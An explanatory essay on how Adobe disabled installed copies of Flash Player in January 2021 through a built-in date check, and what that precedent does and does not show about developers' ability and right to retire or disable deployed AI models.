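# Adobe's shutdown of Flash Player as a precedent for switching off deployed AI models

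## What it means to switch off software that others are already using

Adobe Flash Player was a free program that played animations, games and video inside web browsers, and for years much of the web's moving content needed it. In July 2017 Adobe, the software company that owned it, announced that it would stop supporting the program at the end of 2020, and it did. From 12 January 2021 Adobe also blocked Flash content from running, even in copies that people had installed long before. It did this with a date check, which is code inside the program that stops it working once the computer's clock passes a set date.

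AI developers regularly withdraw old models. Whether Flash is a useful precedent for this depends partly on what "switching off" means, because the phrase covers several acts, and companies often do one without the others.

### Six terms that people run together

A car's navigation unit is enough to tell the terms apart.

| Term | What happens | The navigation unit |
|---|---|---|
| End of support | After a set date the vendor issues no more fixes; the software may still run | Nobody mends faults any more, but the unit still finds the airport |
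| Deprecation | The vendor gives notice that it will withdraw something, which works in the meantime | In March the maker writes that its live-traffic service will close in September |
| Retirement | A service on the vendor's side stops answering; for AI, a hosted model stops answering requests | In September the unit asks for traffic data and gets an error |
| Disablement | An installed copy refuses to work, whether or not it stays on the machine | The driver turns the unit on and sees only a notice |
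| Removal | Someone deletes the installed copy | An update wipes the navigation program |
| Recall | The vendor acts to take back, take out of service or disable copies it has already supplied | The units overheat, and the maker asks every owner to send theirs in |

End of support is what people most easily mistake for a switch-off. Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, but its *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025* confirms that computers running the system still work. They no longer receive fixes by default, but home users who enrol in an extension programme can get them until October 2027. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, applies the term to routers, firewalls and similar devices whose maker no longer monitors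 them for defects or patches them. The agencies worry about these devices because they keep running unpatched.

Flash went through several of these states within weeks. Adobe ended support on 31 December 2020, which it called the "EOL Date" (end of life). The block disabled Flash twelve days later, and Adobe's notice of 13 January 2021 gave the two dates separately. Removal was a further step. Adobe urged people to uninstall the program, but a copy could stay on a machine until its owner did so. Microsoft's *Lifecycle FAQ* (2020) gave a separate timetable for Windows, in which Flash would be off by default from January 2021 and an update would delete its components a little later.

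AI companies mostly use the terms "deprecation" and "retirement". In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the lifecycle page for its Claude models, a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes the same two stages but uses "sunset" and "shut down" for models that nobody can reach any longer. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though previews may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods.

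Retiring a model takes it away from its users but does not necessarily delete it. Anthropic has committed to keeping its retired models in storage and hopes to offer them again some day. OpenAI may in some cases sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

Recall also has a legal meaning in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the recall of an AI system as "any measure aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its taking out of service or the disabling of its use. Withdrawal, in the same article, only stops a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Later amendments to *Article 3* left both definitions unchanged. Because a measure only has to aim at one of the listed results to count as a recall, a recall that fails is still a recall. The recall definition concerns systems supplied to "deployers",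 a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

### Runtimes, weights and three ways of reaching users

Flash Player was a runtime, a program that opens and executes other files. An animator's work was stored in a Flash file, which did nothing until the player opened it. AI models also have two parts. Training produces weights, a file of learned numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, describes them as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. The weights do nothing until an inference program, the runtime in this case, loads them and does the arithmetic. Further training for a particular use produces a fine-tuned model with its own altered weights.

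Adobe blocked the Flash Player runtime but left everyone's Flash files where they were. In an AI system, the counterpart to that runtime could be the weights or the program that runs them. Which one it is depends on how the model reaches its users, and there are three main ways.

A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs on servers that belong to the developer or a cloud partner. Users send requests over the internet, and the weights never leave the data centre. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a study of what people need to use a released AI system, points out that whoever runs such a service can block a user at any time. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) contrasts hosted models with software libraries (packages of ready-made code), whose old versions programmers can keep for as long as they like. Users can't keep a hosted model after it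 is retired, and every request to it fails from the shutdown date.

The retirement dates that Anthropic publishes apply to the platforms it operates itself, while Amazon's Bedrock service and the Google-managed version of Claude have their own dates. A model can therefore be retired on one platform while it still works on another, so the statement that a developer switched a model off may be true only of the developer's own service.

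Other models are stored on the user's machine, but the vendor's software installs, updates and deletes them. Gemini Nano, a small Google model that the Chrome browser can download, is one of these vendor-managed on-device models. The user supplies the disk space and the processor, and may never have chosen the model or known its name.

The last group is open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copy and run. A user who hosts one locally has "no external dependencies", as Solaiman and colleagues put it, so the version stays the same and keeps working whatever the developer does next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, weights "cannot be recalled" after release, in the practical sense that nobody can retrieve the copies. A developer could still attempt a recall as the EU defines the term.

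People who have a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors even in compressed form. Those chips cost about $200,000, not including servers. Smaller models run on a personal computer, but many users of large ones rent machines from a cloud company, which can close their accounts even though the developer cannot.

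### Control points

A control point is something that a copy of the software needs in order to run and that someone other than the user controls. Whoever holds a control point can stop the copies that depend on it. There are five main kinds of control point.

- **Server.** The work happens on somebody else's computers, and the owner can stop answering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through computing power, notes that a cloud company can suspend a customer's account or refuse to run an unlicensed model. This reaches open-weight models too, as long as they run on rented machines.
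- **Update channel.** The vendor's software fetches new versions of itself, and a new version can disable or delete what the old one ran. It works only on copies that go online and accept the update.
- **Date check.** The copy consults the computer's clock and stops after a set day. It needs no connection and no further decision by anyone.
- **Licence key.** The program runs only with a valid key. In *Structured access* (2022), which proposes ways to let people use AI systems without handing over full control of them, a time-limited licence is what would let a developer revoke access to a copy on the user's own hardware.
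- **Hardware.** The chip itself demands permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new one. This would stop whatever the chip was running, not one particular model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates enforcement inside the hardware as still largely theoretical.

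These methods differ mainly in how early the vendor has to plan for a shutdown. The owner of a server can decide to switch it off the same day. A date check or licence key has to be in the program before the copy leaves the vendor, because nobody can add one later to a copy that never contacts anyone. A vendor who wants this option must therefore build it in early, perhaps years before there is any reason to use it.

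A date check is also weaker than control through a server. The check is code on the user's own machine, so someone with enough skill may be able to remove it. The local version of the scheme in *Structured access* therefore needs protections against tampering, such as scrambling the model so that users cannot easily read or alter it. Software on a server doesn't have this weakness because users never hold a copy.

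Someone other than the developer often holds a control point. With Flash, the browser makers and Microsoft had their own update channels and used them alongside Adobe's date check. The claim that "the software can be switched off" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who can do it.

### The argument under test

No published author appears to have explicitly based an argument about AI models on the Flash shutdown. The reasoning below is a reconstruction of how such an argument would have to work.

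1. Adobe disabled copies of Flash Player that people had already installed.
2. Adobe was entitled to do this, and the people affected broadly accepted the result.
3. Deployed AI models are similar to Flash Player in the respects that matter.
4. So AI developers can switch off models already in use, and may do so.

Premise 1 is a matter of record, as long as "disabled" is used in the sense above and not to mean "deleted". Premise 2 combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. People sometimes protest when a company acts within its rights and accept it when a company doesn't, especially if the product was free and its replacement already worked, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the company was entitled to act.

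The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Its phrase "the respects that matter" is a problem because the conclusion claims both that developers are able to switch off deployed models and that they are permitted to, and different respects matter to each claim.

Whether a vendor can switch off software that others are already using is an engineering question. The answer depends on whether there is a mechanism for disabling the software, who controls it and how easily users could bypass it. Adobe's shutdown of Flash Player shows that a vendor can disable an installed program that contains a date check. The same applies to an AI model only if the model, or the runtime it needs, has a comparable mechanism, which has to be checked separately for hosted, vendor-managed and open-weight models.

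Whether a vendor may switch off software depends on licences, contracts, consumer law and whatever the vendor promised when it supplied the copy. It also matters who owns what, whether the user paid, and how much notice the vendor gave. The right to switch software off is separate from the technical ability to do so. A vendor with a working update channel could use it in breach of a contract. A developer might release weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, and be entitled to object when someone breaks it, yet have no means of stopping the copy. Solaiman and colleagues note that customised licences of this sort can be hard to enforce.

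The argument is not about whether a developer should disable a model, though readers are likely to take it that way. A developer may be able and entitled to disable a model and still be wrong to do it. Judging that takes evidence about the consequences of disabling the model and of leaving it in use. For Flash, the danger of leaving unpatched software in use counts in favour of a block. CISA and its partners report that state-backed hackers break into networks through devices past their end of support, so the danger is not hypothetical for software in general. The harm to people who still depended on Flash counts against a block.

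Some of those harms can be measured for hosted AI models. Kim examined public code on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and estimated that 82% of the changes moving an application off a retired model came after the shutdown date. Reading that figure as the share of applications that broke would overstate the damage, because reviewers who checked a sample classed only 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to something in live use. Still, the figure suggests that notice alone leaves many users unprepared.

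Adobe said that it blocked Flash content to help secure users' systems. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that users have to migrate and that researchers lose models they were studying. Even if security justified disabling Flash, retiring models to free capacity would need a separate justification.

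## How the Flash Player block of January 2021 worked

Adobe did not issue an update on 12 January 2021 to block Flash content, although some accounts suggest it did. The Windows Club, a technology news site, wrote that Adobe would launch "an internal update" to stop Flash content from playing. Adobe's own announcement that it "will block Flash content" from that date also sounds as if the company planned to act that day.

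The last general release of Flash Player was version 32.0.0.465, of 8 December 2020. Adobe called it the final scheduled release for all regions outside mainland China, which had its own edition, in release notes quoted in Security Garden's *Adobe Flash Player Update Released* (2020). The code that would stop Flash was already on people's machines by then, because Adobe had put a date check into the releases after version 32.0.0.371 of 12 May 2020. The check took effect when the computer's own clock reached 12 January 2021.

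The best evidence that Flash Player checked the computer's own date comes from users who triggered the block early. On 27 November 2020 Tim (2020), in *Flash player stops working after 12 JAN 2021!*, a thread on Adobe's support forum, reported that Flash worked with his computer's date set to 11 January but stopped when he changed it to 12 January and restarted the browser. He had expected Adobe to stop supporting the program, but was "not expecting it would have a build-in kill switch". Two days later a user in another thread, *Flash Player Real Date of content blocking* (2020), found the same cut-off in Chrome and Edge. An update that Adobe had not yet sent can't explain these results. A command from an Adobe server is also a poor explanation, because Adobe would have had to send it six weeks early and only to people who had changed their clocks.

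Because the check used local time, Flash stopped at different times around the world. The web page *End of Life* records that countries lost it one after another as each reached midnight.

Updates did deliver the block, as in the mistaken account, but months before it took effect. According to an Adobe security bulletin of October 2020, users who had allowed Adobe to install updates got new releases automatically, and everyone else could accept them when prompted. The copies built into Internet Explorer 11 and Edge on Windows 8.1 and 10 also updated automatically. Google used a separate updater for the copy in Chrome, according to *Flash Roadmap*, the public schedule of Chromium, the project behind that browser. From June 2020, the releases sent through these channels contained the date check along with the usual fixes. Adobe therefore needed an update channel to install the check, but not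 to trigger it.

### The first version with the date check

Sources differ on which version of Flash Player was the first affected. Axway's *FLASH EOL*, a support article from a software company whose customers still used Flash, puts a "timebomb" in every version higher than 32.0.0.371. An administrator writing in the forum thread *Impending 12 January flash shutoff* (2021) found the same boundary by setting the clock to future dates. Releases up to and including 32.0.0.371 kept working, and the latest ones did not. Data Horde, a site about digital preservation, says only that the check arrived in versions from mid-2020, while *End of Life* mentions the check only in the most recent version of Flash Player. Adobe's public pages about the shutdown did not name a version.

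These descriptions are consistent given the order of releases. An update notice from HCL BigFix, which makes tools for managing company computers, lists 32.0.0.387 as the direct replacement for 32.0.0.371. Patch My PC (2020), a similar supplier, added 32.0.0.387 to its catalogue on 9 June 2020. So 32.0.0.387 was very probably the first release with the date check. The administrator did not say which later releases he or she had tried, so the evidence for that exact version is mainly Axway's statement.

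The June release, 32.0.0.387, also introduced an allow list, which let administrators exempt chosen sites from the block, although some forum posts seem to suggest otherwise. A user in *How to white list URL* (2020) complained that this version played Flash from sites that were not on the list, and another, in an October 2020 forum thread about installing newer releases on Windows 10, assumed that it had no such feature. An Adobe employee explained the problem in *Why is WhiteListUrlPattern not documented in Adobe Flash Admin guide* (2020). Adobe had first released the feature with setting names that began with "Whitelist" and had renamed them in the next update. Microsoft did not pass that update on to Windows 8 and later because it contained no security fixes, so administrators on those systems who followed the new manual were typing names that their copy of Flash did not recognise. These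 complaints are therefore no reason to date the new code later than June.

Because Microsoft skipped such updates, the final version also differed between machines. Adobe listed 32.0.0.465 as the latest version for most browsers and 32.0.0.445 for the copy embedded in Windows 8.1 and 10. Both versions had the check because they came after 32.0.0.371.

### From the announcement to the block

| Date | Event | Who acted |
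|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2017 | Announcement that support will end in late 2020 | Adobe, with the main browser makers |
| 9 June 2020 | First release with the date check | Adobe |
| September 2020 | Safari 14 no longer loads Flash | Apple |
| October 2020 | Prompts to uninstall Flash begin | Adobe |
| 27 October 2020 | Optional update that removes Flash from Windows | Microsoft |
| 8 December 2020 | Last general release | Adobe |
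| 31 December 2020 | End of support | Adobe |
| 12 January 2021 | Date check takes effect | Adobe, through code already installed |
| 19 January 2021 | Chrome 88 drops Flash | Google |
| 21 January 2021 | Edge 88 drops Flash | Microsoft |
| 26 January 2021 | Firefox 85 drops Flash | Mozilla |
| June and July 2021 | Removal becomes part of regular Windows updates | Microsoft |

Flash use was already falling steeply when Adobe made its announcement. On the same day, Google reported in *So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (Chromium Blog, 2017) that 17% of desktop Chrome users visited a site with Flash on a given day, down from over 80% three years earlier.

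Adobe announced the end of support for Flash Player in 2017, and later argued that more than three years' notice had given developers and businesses enough time to move. But people had much less notice of the exact day their installed copies would stop working. By late November 2020, Adobe's website warned that Adobe would block playback by default once support ended, according to a reply to Tim that quotes the warning. Data Horde's *12 Day Grace Period on the Flash Player Killswitch* reported in December that Adobe had only recently added the date, 12 January, to its page. Tim's clock test shows that the date was in the software by 27 November, so some users may have learned it from their own machines before it appeared on Adobe's site.

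In the thread *Flash Player Real Date of content blocking*, an Adobe employee explained that the twelve-day gap was a grace period for system administrators "surprised by Flash EOL", who would need time to return from their winter holidays and make last-minute changes.

The uninstall prompts that began in October were milder, since users could dismiss them and administrators could suppress them on the machines they managed.

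### What the user saw

From 12 January, a user who opened a page with Flash content saw an icon in place of the game or video. Clicking it opened Adobe's page about the end of Flash in a new tab. MacRumors' *Adobe Flash is Officially Dead After 25 Years* (2021) described the icon that day as a small banner. Data Horde tested the check in advance and found that anything already playing at midnight continued until the user reloaded the page.

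The icon meant that Adobe's check had blocked the content. Other blocks looked different, though probably few users could tell them apart. Older versions of Chrome displayed a bar with the message that Flash Player "was blocked because it is out of date" and a button to update it. No update existed, and the button led to Adobe's page about the end of Flash. Chrome 88 replaced the content with a message that Flash Player was no longer supported. Firefox 85 showed nothing in its place unless the site's author had supplied alternative content. A person who tried the same game in three browsers could therefore get three different results, two of which had nothing to do with Adobe's code.

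### What the browser makers and Microsoft did

Flash Player mostly ran as a plug-in, an add-on that a browser loads when a page calls for it. A browser maker could therefore stop Flash without changing Adobe's program, by releasing a version of its browser that no longer loaded the plug-in. Apple did this with Safari 14 in September 2020. The other browser makers followed within two weeks of Adobe's block, according to dates in a CNET report quoted in Slashdot's *Firefox 85 Hammers the Final Nail Into the Adobe Flash Coffin*. Firefox 85 had no setting to bring Flash back, according to Mozilla's *End of support for Adobe Flash*.

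In January 2021 Google also marked the Flash component as outdated in all older versions of Chrome, and Chrome then blocked it from loading. This was much weaker than dropping the plug-in, because a user could get past the block by choosing "Run this time", though Adobe's own check still applied to any recent copy of Flash Player. Companies could override the mark with a policy setting on Windows, Mac and Linux until September 2021, but the setting had no effect from Chrome 88 onwards.

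Microsoft controlled both a browser and an operating system, and its plans were the most elaborate. It announced in *Update on Adobe Flash Player End of Support* (2020) that from January 2021 Internet Explorer 11 and the older version of Edge would turn Flash off by default and block every Flash version older than update KB4561600. Microsoft's *Security Update for Adobe Flash Player* (2020) describes that update, which dates from 9 June 2020, the day of the first release with Adobe's date check. In these older browsers, Microsoft therefore blocked the versions that lacked the check, and the check blocked the rest. Microsoft did not give this as its reason for the cut-off, and the June release also fixed a security flaw, which would have been reason enough.

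Microsoft removed Flash through a separate Windows update, documented in its *KB4577586* (2020). Users could not uninstall the update and could undo it only by returning Windows to an earlier restore point or reinstalling the system. It removed only the copy of Flash that had come with Windows, not copies that users had installed from other sources or the one inside the newer Edge browser. AskWoody's *Newsletter Archives* (2020) quotes a test by Lawrence Abrams of the news site BleepingComputer, who found Flash still present in Edge after he had installed the update.

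The removal update was optional for months. At first people had to download it manually from Microsoft's catalogue. Microsoft planned to offer it through Windows Update in early 2021 and to recommend it a few months later. It became part of the regular cumulative updates for Windows 10 in June and July 2021, about half a year after the date check took effect.

| Measure | Copies it stopped | Copies it missed |
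|---|---|---|
| Adobe's date check | Plug-in copies newer than 32.0.0.371, in any browser | 32.0.0.371 and older |
| Safari 14, Chrome 88, Edge 88, Firefox 85 | Every version of the plug-in, in that browser | The same plug-in in a browser that still loaded it |
| Chrome's "out of date" mark | Flash in all existing versions of Chrome | Copies whose users clicked past the notice; copies under a company override |
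| Microsoft's version block | Versions older than June 2020, in Internet Explorer 11 and the older Edge | Newer versions, which had Adobe's check |
| Windows removal update | The copy that came with Windows | Copies installed by hand; the copy inside the newer Edge |

Adobe's check was in the browser plug-in. Adobe also offered a stand-alone player, which opened Flash files without a browser. On 31 December, Adobe eLearning's *How to view Flash content after December 31 2020* (2020) predicted that the block would not affect the stand-alone player, and *End of Life* reports that it generally did not.

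Some browsers could still load Flash after January. Internet Explorer 11 could, and so could the newer Edge, through a mode that imitates Internet Explorer. A contributor to Tim's thread also recommended Firefox ESR 78, a slower-changing edition of Firefox with support until October 2021. With one of these, a company could keep a current browser and have only Adobe's date check to deal with.

### The allow list

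Adobe left a way through its own block and described it in the manual for people who manage many computers. Adobe (2020), in the Flash Player 32 administration guide, set out the rules for an allow list. They also show how the block itself worked, which was roughly as follows:

1. A web page asks the browser for a Flash file. If the browser no longer supports the plug-in, nothing further happens.
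2. The browser loads the plug-in, which reads the computer's clock and a settings file called mms.cfg.
3. Before 12 January 2021 the plug-in plays any Flash file, unless an administrator has switched on the allow list.
4. From 12 January the allow list is always on. The plug-in ignores any setting that would switch it off and compares the file's address with the addresses in mms.cfg.
5. If the address matches, the file plays. If not, the user gets the icon.

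Once the date check took effect, Flash Player played only content on the allow list. On an ordinary home computer that list was empty, so no Flash content played.

An administrator could exempt a single file, a folder, a whole site or all the subdomains of a site from the block, but could not use a pattern that covered the entire web. A user named Tim tried two such patterns, one for ordinary and one for encrypted connections, and another user explained that he had to name particular sites. An organisation could therefore keep the applications it knew it needed, but it could not turn the block off for all sites.

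By default, the list also applied to everything a Flash file requested after it loaded. If an administrator listed only the address of an application on the company's internal site, the application would start but could not load an image from its own folder, because the image's address was not on the list. The ordinary version of Flash Player displayed no error message for a blocked request, so an administrator had to install the developer version and read its log to find out what had gone wrong.

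The administrator in *Impending 12 January flash shutoff* had this problem with a company's internal application. One part of it needed Flash, and a replacement was a few months away. With the site on the allow list, the Flash file loaded but could not connect to a program on the same server. Preview mode, which logs what the list would block without blocking it, made everything work again, but the plug-in ignored this mode once the clock reached 12 January. Another setting solved the problem by applying the list only to the first file and letting that file load anything else. An Adobe employee called this "a decent workaround", with the risk that a Flash file loaded this way might bring in malicious content.

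The settings file itself sometimes caused problems. Administrators had to put it on every computer, and in Chrome every user profile needed its own copy. Tim still couldn't get Flash to play after correcting his patterns, and an Adobe employee suspected that the file was in the wrong folder. Axway warned its customers that Windows hides file extensions by default, so a file that appears to be called mms.cfg may really be mms.cfg.txt, which Flash ignores.

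On 12 January a user in Tim's thread complained that companies had to apply for the files they needed and that Adobe was rejecting the applications. An Adobe employee replied that this was wrong, since the allow list required no forms or special files and all recent versions supported it. A home user with permission to edit system files could therefore use it too. *Enable Adobe Flash on Chrome after End of Life* (Wagner, 2021), posted on a personal blog the day after the block, gave instructions that worked in versions of Chrome before 88 if the user also clicked past the browser's own notice.

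Adobe strongly discouraged using the list after support ended, and offered no help to those who did so at their own risk. It referred companies that wanted a maintained player to HARMAN, its licensing partner. Even a site on the list played Flash content only in a browser that still loaded the plug-in. According to Axway's table, the last suitable versions were Chrome 87, Edge 87, Opera 73 and Firefox 84, all of which would soon update automatically. Anyone who stayed with one of these had to turn off the browser's updates, and so went without fixes for the browser as well as for Flash.

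### Six computers on 13 January 2021

On the day after the block, six Windows 10 computers open the same Flash game. The first four use Firefox 84, which still loads the plug-in.

| Computer | Does the game play? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Flash 32.0.0.371, updates off | Yes | The owner, by refusing later releases |
| Flash 32.0.0.465 | No | Adobe |
| Flash 32.0.0.465 with an allow list | Yes, if the game's site is on the list | The administrator, within Adobe's rules |
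| Flash 32.0.0.465 with the clock set back to 11 January | Yes | The user |
| Chrome 88 | No | Google |
| Internet Explorer 11 after the Windows removal update | No | Microsoft, and whoever installed the update |

The game plays in version 32.0.0.371 because this version has no date check. The administrator with the internal application kept it as a fallback. But the owner misses every later fix, including one in the June release and one in October for a critical flaw that could let an attacker run code on the machine. TechRadar's *NCSC stop delaying updates and get rid of Flash now* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned businesses against skipping updates to keep Flash running. Adobe's method made skipping them more tempting, because the releases with the security fixes also contained the date check. If the owner switches to Internet Explorer, Microsoft's block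 on versions older than June 2020 should apply, although Microsoft's announcement did not explain how the block would reach a computer with updates turned off.

The owner of the second computer accepted every update, as Adobe had always advised, so the computer runs version 32.0.0.465 and the owner sees the icon. Adobe decided on the block months earlier and did not need to know that the computer existed.

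The third computer has the same plug-in, and its clock also shows 13 January. The check takes effect as before, but the game's address is on the allow list in mms.cfg, so the game loads. If the user follows a link to a Flash game on an unlisted site, that game does not load.

On the fourth computer, the clock has been set back, and the plug-in cannot detect that the date is false. A user in *Workaround for using Flash it must be possible at own risk* reported that Flash worked again with the date at 11 January 2021. On 25 January, a developer reported the same in *Flash player stops working after 12 Jan 2021* about a desktop program that played Flash files. The remedy is crude because every other program on the computer gets the wrong date too. The user who described the trick for private use added that the company's business customers could not change the dates on their machines. A reader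 of Wagner's blog found it useful on a server with no internet access.

Google released Chrome 88 to the public on 19 January, so the fifth computer must be running a test version on 13 January. This browser never loads Flash Player, so Adobe's check never runs, and the age of the plug-in, the allow list and the clock make no difference.

The sixth computer has the removal update, which was still optional on 13 January, so someone must have chosen to install it. Internet Explorer no longer has a player to load. If the owner had also installed Adobe's plug-in for Firefox by hand, that copy is still on the disk, and whether the game plays in Firefox depends on the plug-in's version, its settings file and the computer's clock.

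## What survived the Flash shutdown, and who was harmed

Adobe's block ended Flash for most home users, but Adobe arranged for two editions to continue, one for paying companies and one for mainland China. Volunteers had also begun to write programs that play Flash files without Adobe's player.

### The edition that companies pay for

Adobe licensed Flash Player's source code to HARMAN, Samsung's audio and car electronics subsidiary, which builds its own copies without the date check. In *“Packaged Browser” solution for extended Flash Player support* (2021), a technical description for customers, HARMAN promises that its commercial copies will generally run "without reference to the current date", though a licence agreement can still include an expiry date. HARMAN also removed the code that looked for updates or reported back over the internet, so it cannot switch off a customer's copy remotely.

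Adobe licensed this edition on the condition that nobody could use it for ordinary browsing. HARMAN therefore writes a scrambled list of permitted addresses into each customer's copy. The paid copies have no time limit, but they restrict content more strictly than Adobe's last free version because customers cannot edit the list. Administrators of the free version could edit theirs in a text file.

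Many customers get the player inside a "packaged browser", a separate application that opens one company's web application and little else. HARMAN's *“Packaged Browser” Solution*, a brochure from 2020, compares it to a browser tab without the navigation buttons. One variant uses the browser engine that Microsoft supplies with Windows. The other contains its own copy of Chromium and also works on Mac and Linux. HARMAN expected to freeze that copy once Chromium dropped the plug-in interface. It would continue to patch Flash, but new flaws in the browser would go unfixed. HARMAN advised customers to restrict which web pages and Flash files the application could open.

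HARMAN planned to release updates every quarter, and to fix flaws within seven days if attackers were already using them. Only companies could get the updates. An Adobe community manager confirmed in the forum thread *Harman Cost for Continued Flash Support* (2020) that HARMAN would not offer downloads to the general public.

HARMAN's support for Flash was due to end in 2023 but continued. Its *Adobe Flash Support*, a page still online in June 2026, notes that a number of companies still use Flash applications and offers them more time to migrate. Wipro (2025), an Indian technology company, announced on 2 December 2025 that it had completed its purchase of HARMAN's Digital Transformation Solutions unit. According to Hughes Hubbard (2025), the law firm that acted for Wipro, that unit is Harman Connected Services, the company that licenses the packaged browser. HARMAN's *Release Notes AIR SDK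 51.3.4* (2026) also directs users of AIR, a related Adobe runtime, to a Wipro address for support.

### The edition for mainland China

China had a separate edition well before the shutdown. In June 2018, Adobe told users in mainland China to download and update Flash Player from flash.cn, and everyone else to keep using Adobe's own site (Adobe, 2018). After Adobe blocked the global edition, its *Update on Flash Player EOL* (2021) named Chongqing Zhongcheng Network Technology as its official distributor for mainland China only. Zhongcheng's edition is for ordinary users as well as companies. Zhongcheng released version 34.0.0.380 for Windows and Mac on 9 June 2026, more than five years after the block.

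Users of Zhongcheng's Chinese edition also got a background program called Flash Helper Service, which they could not close. It collected private information and opened advertising windows. Some people outside China repackaged this edition without the helper, the regional restriction or the date check. In October 2021 Adobe used a copyright notice against one such project, Clean Flash Installer. The repackaged versions might have given home users current security fixes, but only if they trusted an installer from strangers.

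### Why the files still play

The block left the Flash files unchanged. A Flash file, usually ending in .swf, consists of data for shapes, pictures, sounds and a timeline, and often includes instructions in a programming language called ActionScript. Any program that interprets these correctly can play the file. Adobe had published a specification of the format, and in 2008 it dropped the licence terms that barred people from using the specification to write a rival player.

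Ruffle is the best-known independent player. Mike Welsh, who had worked at the games and animation site Newgrounds, started it in 2016, and anyone may copy and change its code. On a web page it works roughly like this:

1. A script on the site, or an extension in the user's browser, finds the place where the page calls for Flash and puts Ruffle there.
2. Ruffle downloads the Flash file and unpacks the shapes, sounds and timeline.
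3. It runs the ActionScript in its own interpreter. ActionScript 3, which arrived in 2006, needs a different interpreter from the two older versions.
4. It draws each frame with the browser's ordinary graphics functions.

Ruffle needs no browser plug-in because it runs as WebAssembly, a code format that current browsers execute with little access to the rest of the computer. Its developers wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind Flash Player's security flaws. Ruffle also let Newgrounds offer some old games on phones for the first time.

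By August 2026, Ruffle supported 99% of the language and 82% of the built-in functions of ActionScript 1 and 2. For ActionScript 3, the figures were about 90% and 82%, and another 10% of the functions partly worked. These percentages don't measure the share of games that work, because a single missing function may break a game. In April 2021, Newgrounds' founder, Tom Fulp, said that most of the site's content from before 2007 ran in Ruffle. The Internet Archive also uses Ruffle, as does *The New York Times* for its old Flash graphics.

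Flashpoint, a volunteer archive, collects Flash files and had saved more than 38,000 games and animations before the shutdown. Users download it and play the games offline. It includes original players and a small server that runs on the user's machine and simulates the websites where the games once ran. This helps with games that start only on their home site.

Neither project can bring back a game whose important parts ran on the owner's servers. FarmVille, a Facebook farming game that needed Flash, closed on 31 December 2020. A player who had saved the game's Flash file would still have lost their farm, because Zynga, the game's owner, stored the farms on its servers.

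### Who lost something in January 2021

The South African Revenue Service still had Flash forms on its online filing site on 12 January 2021, and taxpayers could no longer open them. About two weeks later, the agency released its own browser, a version of Chromium with a Flash Player that lacked the date check. It worked only on Windows and opened only a small set of the agency's pages. This was safer than telling taxpayers to reinstall an old version of Flash in their everyday browser, but the agency was asking the public to install a special program so that it could keep using forms it could have replaced at any time since 2017.

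When Flash stopped working, staff at a railway depot in Dalian, a port city in north-east China, lost the pages on which they looked up operating information. By the depot's own account, they worked for about 20 hours to restore Flash on station computers. They succeeded by installing a copy without the block. Early news reports, which were based on that account, said the railway had been at a standstill for up to 20 hours. There was no mention of stopped trains in the account, and later corrections withdrew the claim. Zhongcheng's edition was available in China, so the depot's computers had presumably been running a global copy.

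Administrators of business systems had a less visible problem. Staff control many servers and storage devices through a web page, and for years manufacturers built these pages in Flash. Older versions of vCenter, VMware's software for managing virtual machines, also had a Flash control page. The servers kept working after 12 January, but administrators who had not prepared could not open the page to change settings or check faults.

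Some software suppliers were also late to move off Flash. BMC sells software for running company IT departments. Its statement *Adobe Flash Player alternatives*, dated 9 December 2020, directed customers who still used its Flash-based products to HARMAN's packaged browser. BMC promised limited support for that arrangement until the end of 2021, to give customers time to upgrade. SAS, which makes data analysis software, put its Flash-dependent products on limited support on the day Adobe's own support ended.

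Schools lost teaching material that nobody had converted, and some had no plan for replacing it. News sites lost interactive coverage of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The files often still existed, but ordinary browsers could no longer play them and the organisations had no one to convert them.

### Was unpatched Flash dangerous enough to justify the block?

Adobe justified the block on security grounds, since it would issue no more patches, and Flash's history supports the concern. CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, lists more than 300 in Flash Player for 2015. In April 2016 Adobe patched a flaw that criminals were already using to infect computers. Users could be at risk without downloading anything, because a malicious Flash file could arrive in an advertisement on a page they trusted.

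Far fewer flaws were being found by 2020, and Adobe's security bulletins for the whole year covered three. HARMAN expected that researchers might publish a number of flaws once support ended, but that very few new ones would follow, because hackers would have little reason to study a program that most people no longer had. HARMAN was selling Flash at the time, so it had an interest in reassuring customers. Its forecast also assumed that home users would lose Flash, so it isn't evidence that Adobe could safely have left Flash running.

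The number of flaws in a program is a poor measure of danger, because attackers need only one that works, as long as enough people have the program. In 2009 the security company Symantec counted 321 flaws in browser plug-ins, only 23 of them in Flash Player. But a flaw that affected both Flash and Adobe Reader was the second most attacked that year.

Few people still needed Flash by the end of 2020. W3Techs, which surveys website technology, found it on about 2.3% of sites that December, down from 28.5% at the start of 2011. Millions of computers probably still had a player that their owners rarely used, and the block removed a risk for those owners with almost no disruption. The shutdown harmed a small group who relied heavily on Flash. The survey figure understates that group because it excludes applications on companies' internal networks.

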